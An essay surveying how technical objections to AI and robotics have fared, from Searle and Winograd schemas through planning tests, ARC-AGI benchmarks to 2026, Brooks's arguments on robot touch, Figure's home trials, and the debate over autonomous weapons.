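The philosopher John Searle made an even broader objection, but it concerned understanding rather than performance. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching one set of symbols with another. By following the rules, he gives answers that people outside can't tell from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. Some critics answered that the whole system, including the rulebook and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise all of it and still not understand the language.

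Since the story grants the program perfect answers, it puts no limit on what AI can do. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless drew three forecasts from the intuitions behind it:

- Philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning may help people design better AI.
- Symbolic AI will not succeed, because its builders mistake labels such as "red" and "block" for understanding.
- Other things being equal, a team that builds with brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that programs a standard computer.

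In 2014 they counted the first two as correct because researchers had moved away from symbolic AI. They thought it was too early to judge the third. The forecast about symbolic AI still looks right. The one about philosophy looks weaker, because LLMs became fluent through training on text, and it is hard to name a philosophical advance that this training depended on. The claim that philosophy "may help" is also difficult to refute.

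The forecast about components has held up badly so far. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people held two text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona, and GPT-4.5 ran on standard chips. Its artificial neurons are partly inspired by the brain, but Searle's argument treats a simulated neuron as only part of the program. His defenders could point out that nobody has put comparable money into brain-like hardware, so the two have never been compared with other things equal.

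### Winograd schemas

A test can make an objection precise enough to check. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed one based on pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. Researchers assumed that a program would need common sense to tell the difference. They picked one sentence from each pair at random, so a simple rule such as "choose the nearest noun" would be right only half the time.

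*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces what happened. At a contest in 2016, no system did much better than chance. In 2018, on a related test, systems based on an early transformer did no better than always giving the most common answer. Accuracy on the standard set of 273 sentences then reached 72.5 percent in May 2019 and 90.1 percent that November. Guessing earns 50 percent, so those scores covered 45 and 80 percent of the distance from chance to a perfect score. The objection had lasted eight years, with almost no progress in the first seven to extrapolate from.

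Transformers, a new design, ended it after developers trained them on large amounts of text and then tuned them on similar problems. But Kocijan and colleagues, who include Levesque's collaborators and the psychologist Gary Marcus, deny that this success showed common sense. Several people had warned at the start that systems might succeed without it, so it is hard to accuse Kocijan and colleagues of moving the goalposts. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that the challenge would attract clever tricks for one narrow kind of sentence. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, predicted that a smart graduate student could solve the challenge, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

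The objection that AI couldn't pass this test was wrong within a decade, but people could still object that AI lacked common sense. This was reasonable in 2019, when the winning systems could do little besides pass the test. It became harder to defend once general-purpose LLMs could resolve the test's ambiguous pronouns without special tuning and explain their answers.

### Marcus on reliability and Kambhampati on planning

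Marcus has criticised neural networks for longer than most. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) he listed ten limits of deep learning, including a need for huge amounts of data, poor performance in situations unlike the training examples, and answers that people can't fully trust. He wanted to combine it with symbolic methods, not abandon it. In 2020 he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, gave GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die.

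Later models stopped making mistakes like that one. Marcus has replied that fixing examples doesn't fix the underlying fault, and that the general complaint about reliability still stands. He has a point, but it's hard to judge whether such a general complaint has been met. Every system so far has been less than fully reliable, as people are, and the complaint doesn't include a level of reliability that would be enough.

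Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues at Arizona State University made the sharper claim that LLMs can't plan. One of their tests is Blocksworld, in which a planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks in a legal order. A disguised version keeps the same rules but replaces the names of the actions with misleading words. The new names don't affect how well ordinary planning programs do. If they affect how well a model does, it is probably relying on familiar text.

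| Test | Best plain LLM, 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | Under 5% | 52.8% |
| Larger Blocksworld problems (20 to 40 steps) | Not given | 23.6% |

These results come from the Arizona group's own paper, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). o1, an early reasoning model, extended the existing design rather than replacing it, and it overcame much of the limit about two years after the group's first paper on the problem. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a well-known planning program. GPT-5 still did worse when they disguised the names in the problems, but its results fell less than those of earlier models.

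In 2024, Kambhampati's group proposed a remedy in which an LLM suggests plans and a separate program checks them. Their objection was about LLMs working alone, so anyone who quoted "LLMs can't plan" as a forecast about AI applied it more broadly than they did.

### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its replies

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks needs at least this many moves:

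2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 255 moves with eight disks and 1,023 with ten. *The Illusion of Thinking* reported that on this and other puzzles, reasoning models beat plain LLMs at medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both fell to zero beyond some point. As the puzzles approached that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving the models the correct method in the instructions hardly helped.

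Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists the model Claude Opus as a co-author. He pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three have no solution, and that the Apple team had counted the models' failure to find one as an error. He attributed the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi to the limit on answer length. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves, models did well even with fifteen disks.

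Another team, led by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela, then repeated the tests and got results that supported each side in part. When the river crossings were solvable, the models easily handled more than a hundred pairs. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, and the limit on length can't fully explain that.

That failure didn't last long either. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. They gave each move to a fresh call of a small LLM and had several calls vote, accepting an answer once it led by *k* votes. If each call is right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the chance that the vote is right is:

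*p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

If *p* is 0.99, for example, the chance of a million correct moves in a row without voting is practically zero. Requiring a lead of three votes raises it to about 34 percent, and a lead of four to about 99 percent. The researchers supplied the method and cut the task into single moves, so the result doesn't show whether the model could have found the method itself. But the Apple team had also supplied the method in one of its tests, and the models it tested still failed.

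### Chollet's ARC tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed the first Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. He objected that AI systems draw on what they have memorised and can't learn a new skill from a few examples. Each puzzle in the test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5 percent in 2024. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with far more computation. LLMs that answer without reasoning still did badly on the test in March 2026, so Chollet was right about the design he had criticised. Letting models reason solved the problem after making them much larger had not.

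The ARC Prize foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. The winner of that year's contest, in which programs have to run offline on limited hardware, scored 24.03 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 four teams passed 85 percent and the best reached 91.25 percent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one entry, a system built on an open LLM. Several agents write and test programs that might transform one grid into the other, and another agent revises the results. The system scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices rather than any single idea.

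ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of simple video games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal. The score compares the number of actions an AI needs with the number people needed the first time they played. An AI scores 100 percent if it finishes every level in no more actions than they did.

| 2026 | System | Score on non-public games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
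| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | 100% |

AI models' failures on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which looked fundamental in the spring, turned out to be partly due to the test set-up. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recorded games and found, among other faults, that models could tell what a single action did but drew the wrong conclusions about how the game worked. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories.

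The software around the model could make an even bigger difference. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. They scored about 99 percent on the public games without changing the models' weights. Their procedure replayed games that had gone badly, with a second model or at a higher effort setting, and kept the better score. This inflates the result somewhat, but other agents could practise on the same public games and most did far worse. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95 percent on these games with the procedure and 13 percent without it. A critic who inferred from GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores in July that it lacked the ability would have been wrong about that model, not only about later ones.

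ARC Prize also had an objection. Before the launch, it expected that AI would still need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison comes from tests with roughly 500 members of the public.

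When Astra could run code, it wrote its own planning tools. For a maze with guards, it built a route finder, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against the game. This is close to the arrangement Kambhampati recommended, except that the model wrote the checker. Marcus argued similarly in 2025 that models which rely on code had vindicated his call for symbolic methods. He is right that symbols returned, but a trained network produced them as needed, whereas people had to write the rules for the symbolic AI of the 1970s. The systems of 2026 are therefore an extension of neural networks, and they fit poorly with a forecast that neural networks had reached a wall.

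The Decoder reports that Chollet saw only two positions on ARC-AGI-3. Either AGI is possible, in which case a true AGI will eventually solve the test because ordinary people can, or AI will always need human help with each new task. If he is right, a system must be able to pass the test to count as AGI, but passing isn't proof of AGI. ARC Prize accordingly declines to call Astra AGI, and notes that the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

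### What software still did badly in 2026

The same results also show a limit that persists. In the standard set-up, Astra has to choose which notes to carry forward. At its highest effort setting, it scored 62.7 percent under this arrangement and 98.6 percent when it could also keep its hidden reasoning. With the reasoning kept, it scored 96.7 percent even at its lowest effort setting. Having to choose what to remember therefore lowered Astra's score more than having less time to think did.

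Playing the test games did not change the model's weights either. Agents in Frieder's system write confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs into files. These files get around the inability to learn on the job that Patel complained of, and they are enough for a game that lasts a few hours. It is unclear whether they would be enough for a job that lasts years.

Cost is also a limit, at least under ARC Prize's own definition of AGI, which requires human-level efficiency. Astra's best run on the non-public games cost $18,817. The foundation paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for roughly 1,470 human attempts. If prices keep falling as they have, this limit should be among the first to disappear.

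Language models have continued to fabricate answers through several generations. In OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues blame much of the problem on how tests are scored. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model gains by always guessing. If it loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, guessing raises its expected score only when its chance of being right is above *t*. With *t* = 0.75, for example, it loses three points for a wrong answer.

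On one test of obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1 percent of the questions and got 75 percent wrong. The later GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent and got 26 percent wrong, although it also got slightly fewer right. These 2025 figures suggest that fabrication depends at least partly on how developers train and test models, and less on the transformer itself.

Poor judgement in open-ended work, such as designing evaluations for METR's staff, may be the weakness that applies most widely. Proof checkers and games can show when a model is wrong, but nothing comparable exists for choosing a worthwhile question. Any later design would also lack such a checker.

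### Counting objections fairly

Cases like these can't show what share of objections fail, because what became of an objection affects whether people remember it. Suppose that half of all objections fail within ten years, and that people remember 40 percent of those that failed, as cautionary tales, but only 10 percent of those that held. Then 80 percent of the remembered objections will have failed. If the two rates are swapped, because people are more likely to remember critics who were right, the figure is 20 percent.

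| Objection | Made | Fell | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship chess | 1965 | 1997 | Scale |
| Varied images | 1965 | 2012 | New design |
| Ambiguous everyday language | 1965 | About 2020 | New design |
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | 2019 | New design |
| First ARC test | 2019 | 2024 | Extension |
| Standard Blocksworld | 2022 | 2024 | Extension |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | 2026 | Extension |
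| Long Tower of Hanoi | 2025 | 2025 | Extension |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 | 2026 | Extension and newer models |

The times get much shorter down the table, but this exaggerates how much faster objections are falling. An objection from 2025 can appear here as fallen only if it fell within two years, and those that will last until 2050 are missing. The later objections are also narrower, and a claim like "AI can't solve these puzzles" is easier to refute than one like "AI can't cope with ambiguity".

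A fair count of how past objections turned out needs a list written before the results were known. No systematic count of technical objections to AI seems to exist, but Marcus has provided two small lists. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on five things that AI would not do by 2029: follow a film, answer questions about a novel reliably, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. He would lose if AI managed three. AI has since written long proofs that a computer can check, so it may manage the last item, though handling any published proof is a demanding standard.

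In 2024 Marcus made a second bet, with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI would do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if it did, and Brundage would give $20,000 if it didn't. Judged by the money alone, the bet made sense for Brundage only if he was at least 91 percent sure of winning (20,000/22,000). Fifteen items from one critic are too few for a base rate, and Marcus chose them himself, but he did so before the outcomes were known.

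The cases support Erdil's view that objections don't survive a change of design. None of the limits that Dreyfus found in symbolic programs turned out to limit what neural networks could eventually do. In five of the nine cases, developers answered the objection by extending the existing design. The earlier illustrative calculation allowed for replacements but not extensions, so it overstated how well objections hold up over short periods.

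The older cases favour Brooks on timing. Someone who believed Dreyfus in 1965 would have been right about chess, images and everyday language in 1975 and in 1990, and badly wrong only in a forecast for 2015 or later. Symbolic AI led the field for about twenty years after his paper, and the design that replaced it took decades more to mature, so a sound objection to one family of designs remained a good guide for a quarter of a century. Whether today's objections will last as long depends on how soon developers extend or replace LLMs, which can't be predicted from the objections.

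## Robots: objections about hands, homes and battlefields

Objections to robots have lasted longer than most objections to software. Sixty-five years after Heinrich Ernst's block-stacking hand, robot hands are still far clumsier than a child's. Most are parallel jaw grippers, a mid-1960s design with two fingers that move together and apart. Brooks compares one he used at Stanford in the 1970s with one his company sold in the 2010s, and the only difference he finds is a camera in the newer hand. Meanwhile, researchers have largely replaced hand-written geometry with neural networks for controlling robots that handle objects. Robotics is therefore good evidence that an objection can still hold after the design changes. But roboticists disagree about what causes the clumsiness, and each proposed cause implies a different forecast.

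### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent most of the 1970s trying to get a robot across a room. By 1979 the robot succeeded three times out of four, but took five hours to travel 90 feet. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

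Moravec's explanation is that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has had a long time to improve the parts of the brain that do it. By contrast, he guesses in *The Universal Robot* that the rational thinking used in chess is less than a hundred thousand years old. He thinks people are not very good at it, but did not notice until computers began to compete with them. People underrate sight and movement because everyone has these abilities, as do most animals.

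The evolutionary explanation predicts roughly which tasks will be hard, but it has exceptions. Sight evolved long before language, yet neural networks learned to label photographs years before they could hold a conversation. Moving around is an ancient ability too, and it is now what robots do best. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed 14 tasks and found that robots were already delivering food and inspecting underwater equipment commercially, while most work that involves handling objects remained in the laboratory. The paper explains this gap without reference to evolution: a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

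The supply of data probably matters as well, since the web is full of text and pictures but holds almost no records of touch. Engineers can reduce that shortage. A forecaster who relied on evolution alone would tend to expect hard tasks to stay hard, because nothing can change when a skill evolved.

### Moravec's forecast for 2040

In *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, December 1999), Moravec forecast that human-sized robots with minds in many ways like a lizard's would do simple chores by 2010. By 2040, he expected a freely moving machine with a person's intellectual abilities. *Waiting for the day when robots replace humans* (Irish Times) describes the generations in between, which he placed about ten years apart because he expected computing power to keep growing quickly.

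| Generation | Expected | What it would do | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2010 | Vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish, without learning from experience | Separate machines vacuum floors and deliver food, but no product does all four chores |
| Mouse | 2020 | Learn from experience | Robots learn from recordings and practice, mostly before they start work |
| Monkey | 2030 | Learn quickly by rehearsing in simulation | Companies train robots to walk in simulation |
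| Human | 2040 | Match human intellect and move freely | Software does much intellectual work, but without a capable body |

Moravec's first generation of robots is at least sixteen years late. Taking out the rubbish is an example of a simple chore that robots have only partly managed. Rivière and Denain found that Tesla's Optimus had dropped a bag into an outdoor bin, and that a one-armed robot from Loki Robotics had carried one out of a building about ten times more slowly than a person would. Neither had closed the bag or lifted it out of an indoor bin. In *Robots*, a later timetable, Moravec had already moved the arrival of these lizard-like machines, which do most simple chores, to 2020.

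Moravec also got the order of events wrong. He expected robots to retrace evolution, with human reasoning last, but by 2026 AI was proving famous theorems and no robot could be trusted to tidy a house. That gap is consistent with Moravec's paradox. The third generation's method, learning in simulation, also came early. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for balance and walking that Figure trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once.

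One reason may be that he misjudged what robots lacked. He wrote in 1999 that mechanical arms adequate for manual work already existed, and that the missing part was an artificial brain. If that were the whole problem, the enormous growth in computing power since then should have brought the chore robot much closer. Brooks thinks the hand is a bigger obstacle. He reports that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

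### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks's September 2025 essay begins with three successes of machine learning: turning speech into text, labelling images, and producing fluent language. Companies building humanoids hope to repeat these by training a network on a great deal of data on people using their hands. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers had first found a good way to capture the signal.

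Developers typically cut a speech recording into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each one into frequency bands, rather than simply feeding the network the loudness of the sound. These techniques come from telephone engineers, who had to compress calls while keeping them intelligible. If a listener can understand a compressed call, it must still contain everything needed to understand speech.

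For images, software first arranges the numbers from the camera into a grid, so that neighbouring points stay together. The first layers of a convolutional network then detect the same patterns everywhere in the picture, so the network can recognise a cat in any corner. The Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima took this idea from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. For language, people had already invented writing, which represents it as symbols. Developers break English text into about 50,000 kinds of token and give each kind a position in a space of many dimensions (12,288 in GPT-3), so that tokens with similar uses lie close together.

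Touch has no such history. Nobody has needed to send it down a telephone line, and Brooks thinks nobody yet knows which parts of the signal to keep. According to a review of research from the 1970s, the hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to steady pressure and others to the tiny vibrations of an object that has begun to slip. Muscles and tendons add information about stretch and force. Since video captures none of this directly, Brooks concludes that companies are collecting the wrong data.

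He supports the argument with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numb from an anaesthetic, though she can still feel with the rest of her hand. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, cannot pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles to turn the next one round. Lighting a match takes her about four times as long.

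The woman's difficulty lighting a match without feeling in her fingers shows how much people rely on touch, but it doesn't show that a machine must. One of Brooks's readers pointed out in a comment that she had learned to light matches with feeling in her fingers and then suddenly lost it. A system that had never had touch might learn to use other clues. She also lit the match in the end, and a robot that took half a minute to do so could still be useful. Brooks told another reader that robots wouldn't learn the tasks at all with current approaches, and that he was not arguing about speed.

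A third reader cited a woman born without a sense of touch, who lives independently and has a job, as proof that dexterity doesn't require touch. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk, and that the dexterity she shows in videos is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. That seems right. We know from human hands that such dexterity is possible with touch, but we have no comparable proof for sight alone.

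Brooks's argument is weaker where he draws a general rule from three successes. LLMs became fluent without the experience of the world that researchers had thought necessary, and Brooks admits he was as surprised as anyone. Image recognition now also needs less built-in structure than he describes. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google showed that a transformer that cuts a picture into patches can match convolutional networks, given enough training data. Brooks could reply that the picture still has to come from a camera, and that no comparable device exists for recording touch.

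Brooks also has an objection that more sensors would not answer. Robots usually learn a policy, a rule that turns the sensor readings at each moment into the next action. He suspects that people instead follow a plan made up of smaller tasks and use touch to adjust it as they go. If so, researchers have to find out what a robot should learn, as well as what data it should learn from. That problem could persist even after cameras and today's networks are replaced. It is one reason he expects the difficulty to remain, even though he also expects plenty of humanoids in fifteen years, in shapes unlike today's.

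### His dates for hands and homes

In 2018 Brooks predicted that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030 but by 2040, adding "I hope!" He expected no laboratory demonstration before 2026 of a robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He expected an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

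In July 2026 Brooks judged the two product dates to be "in real danger", because nobody had demonstrated the ability even in a laboratory. A late product can't disprove a "no earlier than" prediction, so he was evidently treating these as the dates when he expected the products. He complained that the homes in videos of humanoid robots are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people around. He knows the problem unusually well, because one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes. But he also runs a company whose wheeled robots compete with humanoids for investors' money.

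Brooks makes a firmer prediction in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, where he writes that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". Robots with good hands in use before then would prove him wrong. The prediction rules out dexterous hands for about six years longer than the one he made in 2018. It is still much more modest than his remark that matching human workers "within decades" is fantasy, because he says his five predictions don't cover what happens after the ten years.

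### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Two months after Brooks's verdict on homes, the humanoid maker Figure published the most relevant test so far. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and posted four hours of video of its robots working there. Figure had not collected data in these homes or retrained the robots for them. Some of the most detailed press accounts are Chinese, and 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) gives the results for each chore:

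| Chore | Required for success | Successes in 140 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet in place, bed covered | 94 (67%) |
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 87 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 in the basket | 56 (40%) |
| **All chores** | | **237 of 420 (56%)** |

According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* (2026), Figure gave no credit for partial success and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The homes and objects were new to the robots, but they had already practised all three chores elsewhere.

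The strict scoring makes the robots look less reliable at each step than they were. If every toy were equally hard and errors were independent, a 40 percent chance of collecting 14 toys would mean about a 94 percent chance for each toy (0.94<sup>14</sup> ≈ 0.4). Likewise, 62 percent for four towels would mean about 89 percent per towel. But an owner wants the whole job done, and if success at one chore did not affect the others, a robot would complete all three on the first attempt only 17 percent of the time (0.67 × 0.62 × 0.40).

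Figure attributes the result to Index, a large dataset of human behaviour that people contribute through a phone app. A network trained on the same examples of the chores, but without Index, completed only 9 percent of trials. Index therefore helped a great deal, but the 9 percent is a weak baseline because that network started from random weights, whereas Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a network already trained on images and text. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports a more useful comparison. With half as much data on the chores, the new model did as well in 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had done in a single place where Figure had collected data.

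Figure's *Introducing Index* calls generalisation "a data problem", and the company now says it has found a scaling law. When it trained on one, two, four and eight times as much human data, the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell steadily, and Figure could closely forecast the last result from the first three. But the law covers only three doublings, and it describes prediction error, not finished chores. To reach 99.9 percent success, the low end of what Brooks thinks useful, Figure would have to cut failures from 44 percent to 0.1 percent, a factor of 440. If each doubling of the data halved the failures, that would take about nine doublings. If each removed only a fifth of them, it would take 27, or more than a hundred million times as much data. Both rates are hypothetical, and Figure's law does not show which is closer to the truth.

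Two other roboticists were unimpressed, 极客公园 reports. Tony Zhao, whose company Sunday Robotics is a direct rival, wrote that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. His own robot had folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1 percent. At that rate it would fold four garments in a row about 96 percent of the time. Figure's trials required four towels in a row, but the tasks and conditions differed, so the comparison is rough. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoids, argued that the 56 percent proves that robots trained by imitation cannot generalise at all, because generalising means working every time in a new place. Few people would meet that standard, and the gap between 9 and 56 percent is hard to explain unless the robots carried over something they had learned elsewhere.

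Figure also ran the trials itself, although its evaluators worked blind. I would not treat 56 percent as typical unless an outside group had chosen the homes.

The 30 homes also looked like well-lit show homes to 极客公园's reporter. The robots were slow, and one took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

### What the trials leave untested

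The trials count against Brooks's complaint that humanoids perform only on film sets. They come close to the demonstration he found missing in July, although none of the three chores requires a robot to climb stairs or work around a family. They provide much less evidence about touch. Brooks's essay quotes his colleague, the roboticist Benjie Holson, on why robots can fold towels and T-shirts without a sense of touch. The robot only has to open and close its hands, it can see whether it has a grip, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. Chores involving beds and toys are probably similar. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that a robot learned to find its way through cluttered rooms from human video alone, but walking through them doesn't require a sense of touch in the fingers either.

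Holson also proposed a better test, a "Robot Olympics" of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. By February 2026 the company Physical Intelligence had attempted several of them, and Rivière and Denain put its average success rate at about 52 percent. One of its robots put a key in a lock and turned it, which Holson had considered extremely hard without a sense of force. That is some evidence against Brooks, since it came within months of his essay. But the robot had practised on those locks, and nobody had shown that it could open others.

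Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) argues instead that the biggest challenge in robotics is generalisation, not dexterity, because a robot has to do even simple tasks in new places with new objects. Figure's results suggest that more data can reduce that difficulty. But if Brooks is right, progress should slow when companies move from folding towels to tasks such as fastening buttons.

The design Brooks criticised is already changing. Figure's newer robots have touch sensors in their fingertips and cameras in their palms, and Helix 02 uses both. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group attached a robot hand to a glove, so that the wearer's fingers move the robot's. The robot hand records what it touches, while the wearer feels some of the force at the joints. Brooks considers this an improvement on video, but still a long way from capturing everything a human hand senses.

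Robots already do some delicate work where engineers can control the surroundings. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm with force sensors, picks items ranging from books to bags of sweets in a warehouse area without people. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed, with 99 percent reliability. Neither example shows that the same machines could work in a kitchen, where engineers have less control.

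### What would refute Brooks

Brooks's claims need different tests. A robot trained only on ordinary video, with no touch or force sensing in its hands, would refute his claim about data if it could reliably light matches, find objects in a bag it can't see into, and fasten buttons on shirts it had never handled. Outsiders would have to run the test, but the robot could be slow. A robot with good touch sensors that passed the same test would support the claim.

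That second robot would still refute his forecast if people could buy it before 2036 and it handled most of Holson's tasks in unfamiliar homes, because its dexterity would not be pathetic, whatever sensors it used. His stronger claim about "decades" would be wrong only if humanoids did ordinary manual jobs as well as people and at lower cost. Figure's 56 percent on three chores is far from either result, but a similar score on buttons, keys and jars in 2027 would be a good reason to move a forecast based on his argument to an earlier date.

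### Robots that fall over

Brooks's other objection to humanoids concerns walking. Today's machines keep their balance with stiff legs and powerful motors that pump energy into the body when it begins to tip. If the robot falls anyway, its legs can swing out hard enough to injure someone. Small humanoids seem safe, but the danger grows quickly with size. Doubling every length multiplies the mass by 2³ = 8, and Brooks reckons the energy rises at least as much. In a simple fall, the energy rises by a factor of 16, because the heavier body also drops twice as far. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot.

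This objection applies to one family of designs, and Brooks names the remedy, a new type of mechanical system. Wheels would avoid part of the problem. In a comment on his essay, someone apparently from the humanoid maker Agility Robotics called 24 months, or late 2027, a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure in a factory. Brooks told him not to expect one that soon.

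Companies can sell or use robots before anyone has answered these objections, by keeping people away from the robots or having experts supervise them remotely. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. BMW added safety barriers and partitions. For homes, 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid whose owners can ask a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar tasks. The number of humanoids sold or in use is therefore a poor measure of dexterity.

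### Robots that choose targets

The dispute over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision, also depends on what robots can perceive. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) that robots could not meet the laws of war's requirement to distinguish combatants from civilians. He said their sensors and vision software were not good enough to recognise someone who was wounded or surrendering, or a fighter without a uniform. Programmers also had no usable definition of a civilian, because the Geneva Conventions' 1977 protocol defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. Finally, he said robots lacked the common sense to interpret a situation. For example, a man digging beside a road at night may be laying a bomb or repairing a drain, and a sharper image would not show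 which.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accepted that robots could not yet do this. His claim was about future robots, which he compared with real soldiers, not perfect ones. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. A robot does not feel fear or want revenge. It does not have to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait to fire until it is more certain.

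Arkin also designed software he called an "ethical governor", which would allow a robot to fire only if its orders required it and no rule of war forbade it. But the governor depends on what the robot perceives. If the robot mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the governor can let it fire at the farmer even if its rules are correct. Arkin's argument therefore needs a forecast that robots' perception will improve enough, and he gave better reasons to think that robots would be calm than to think that they would see well.

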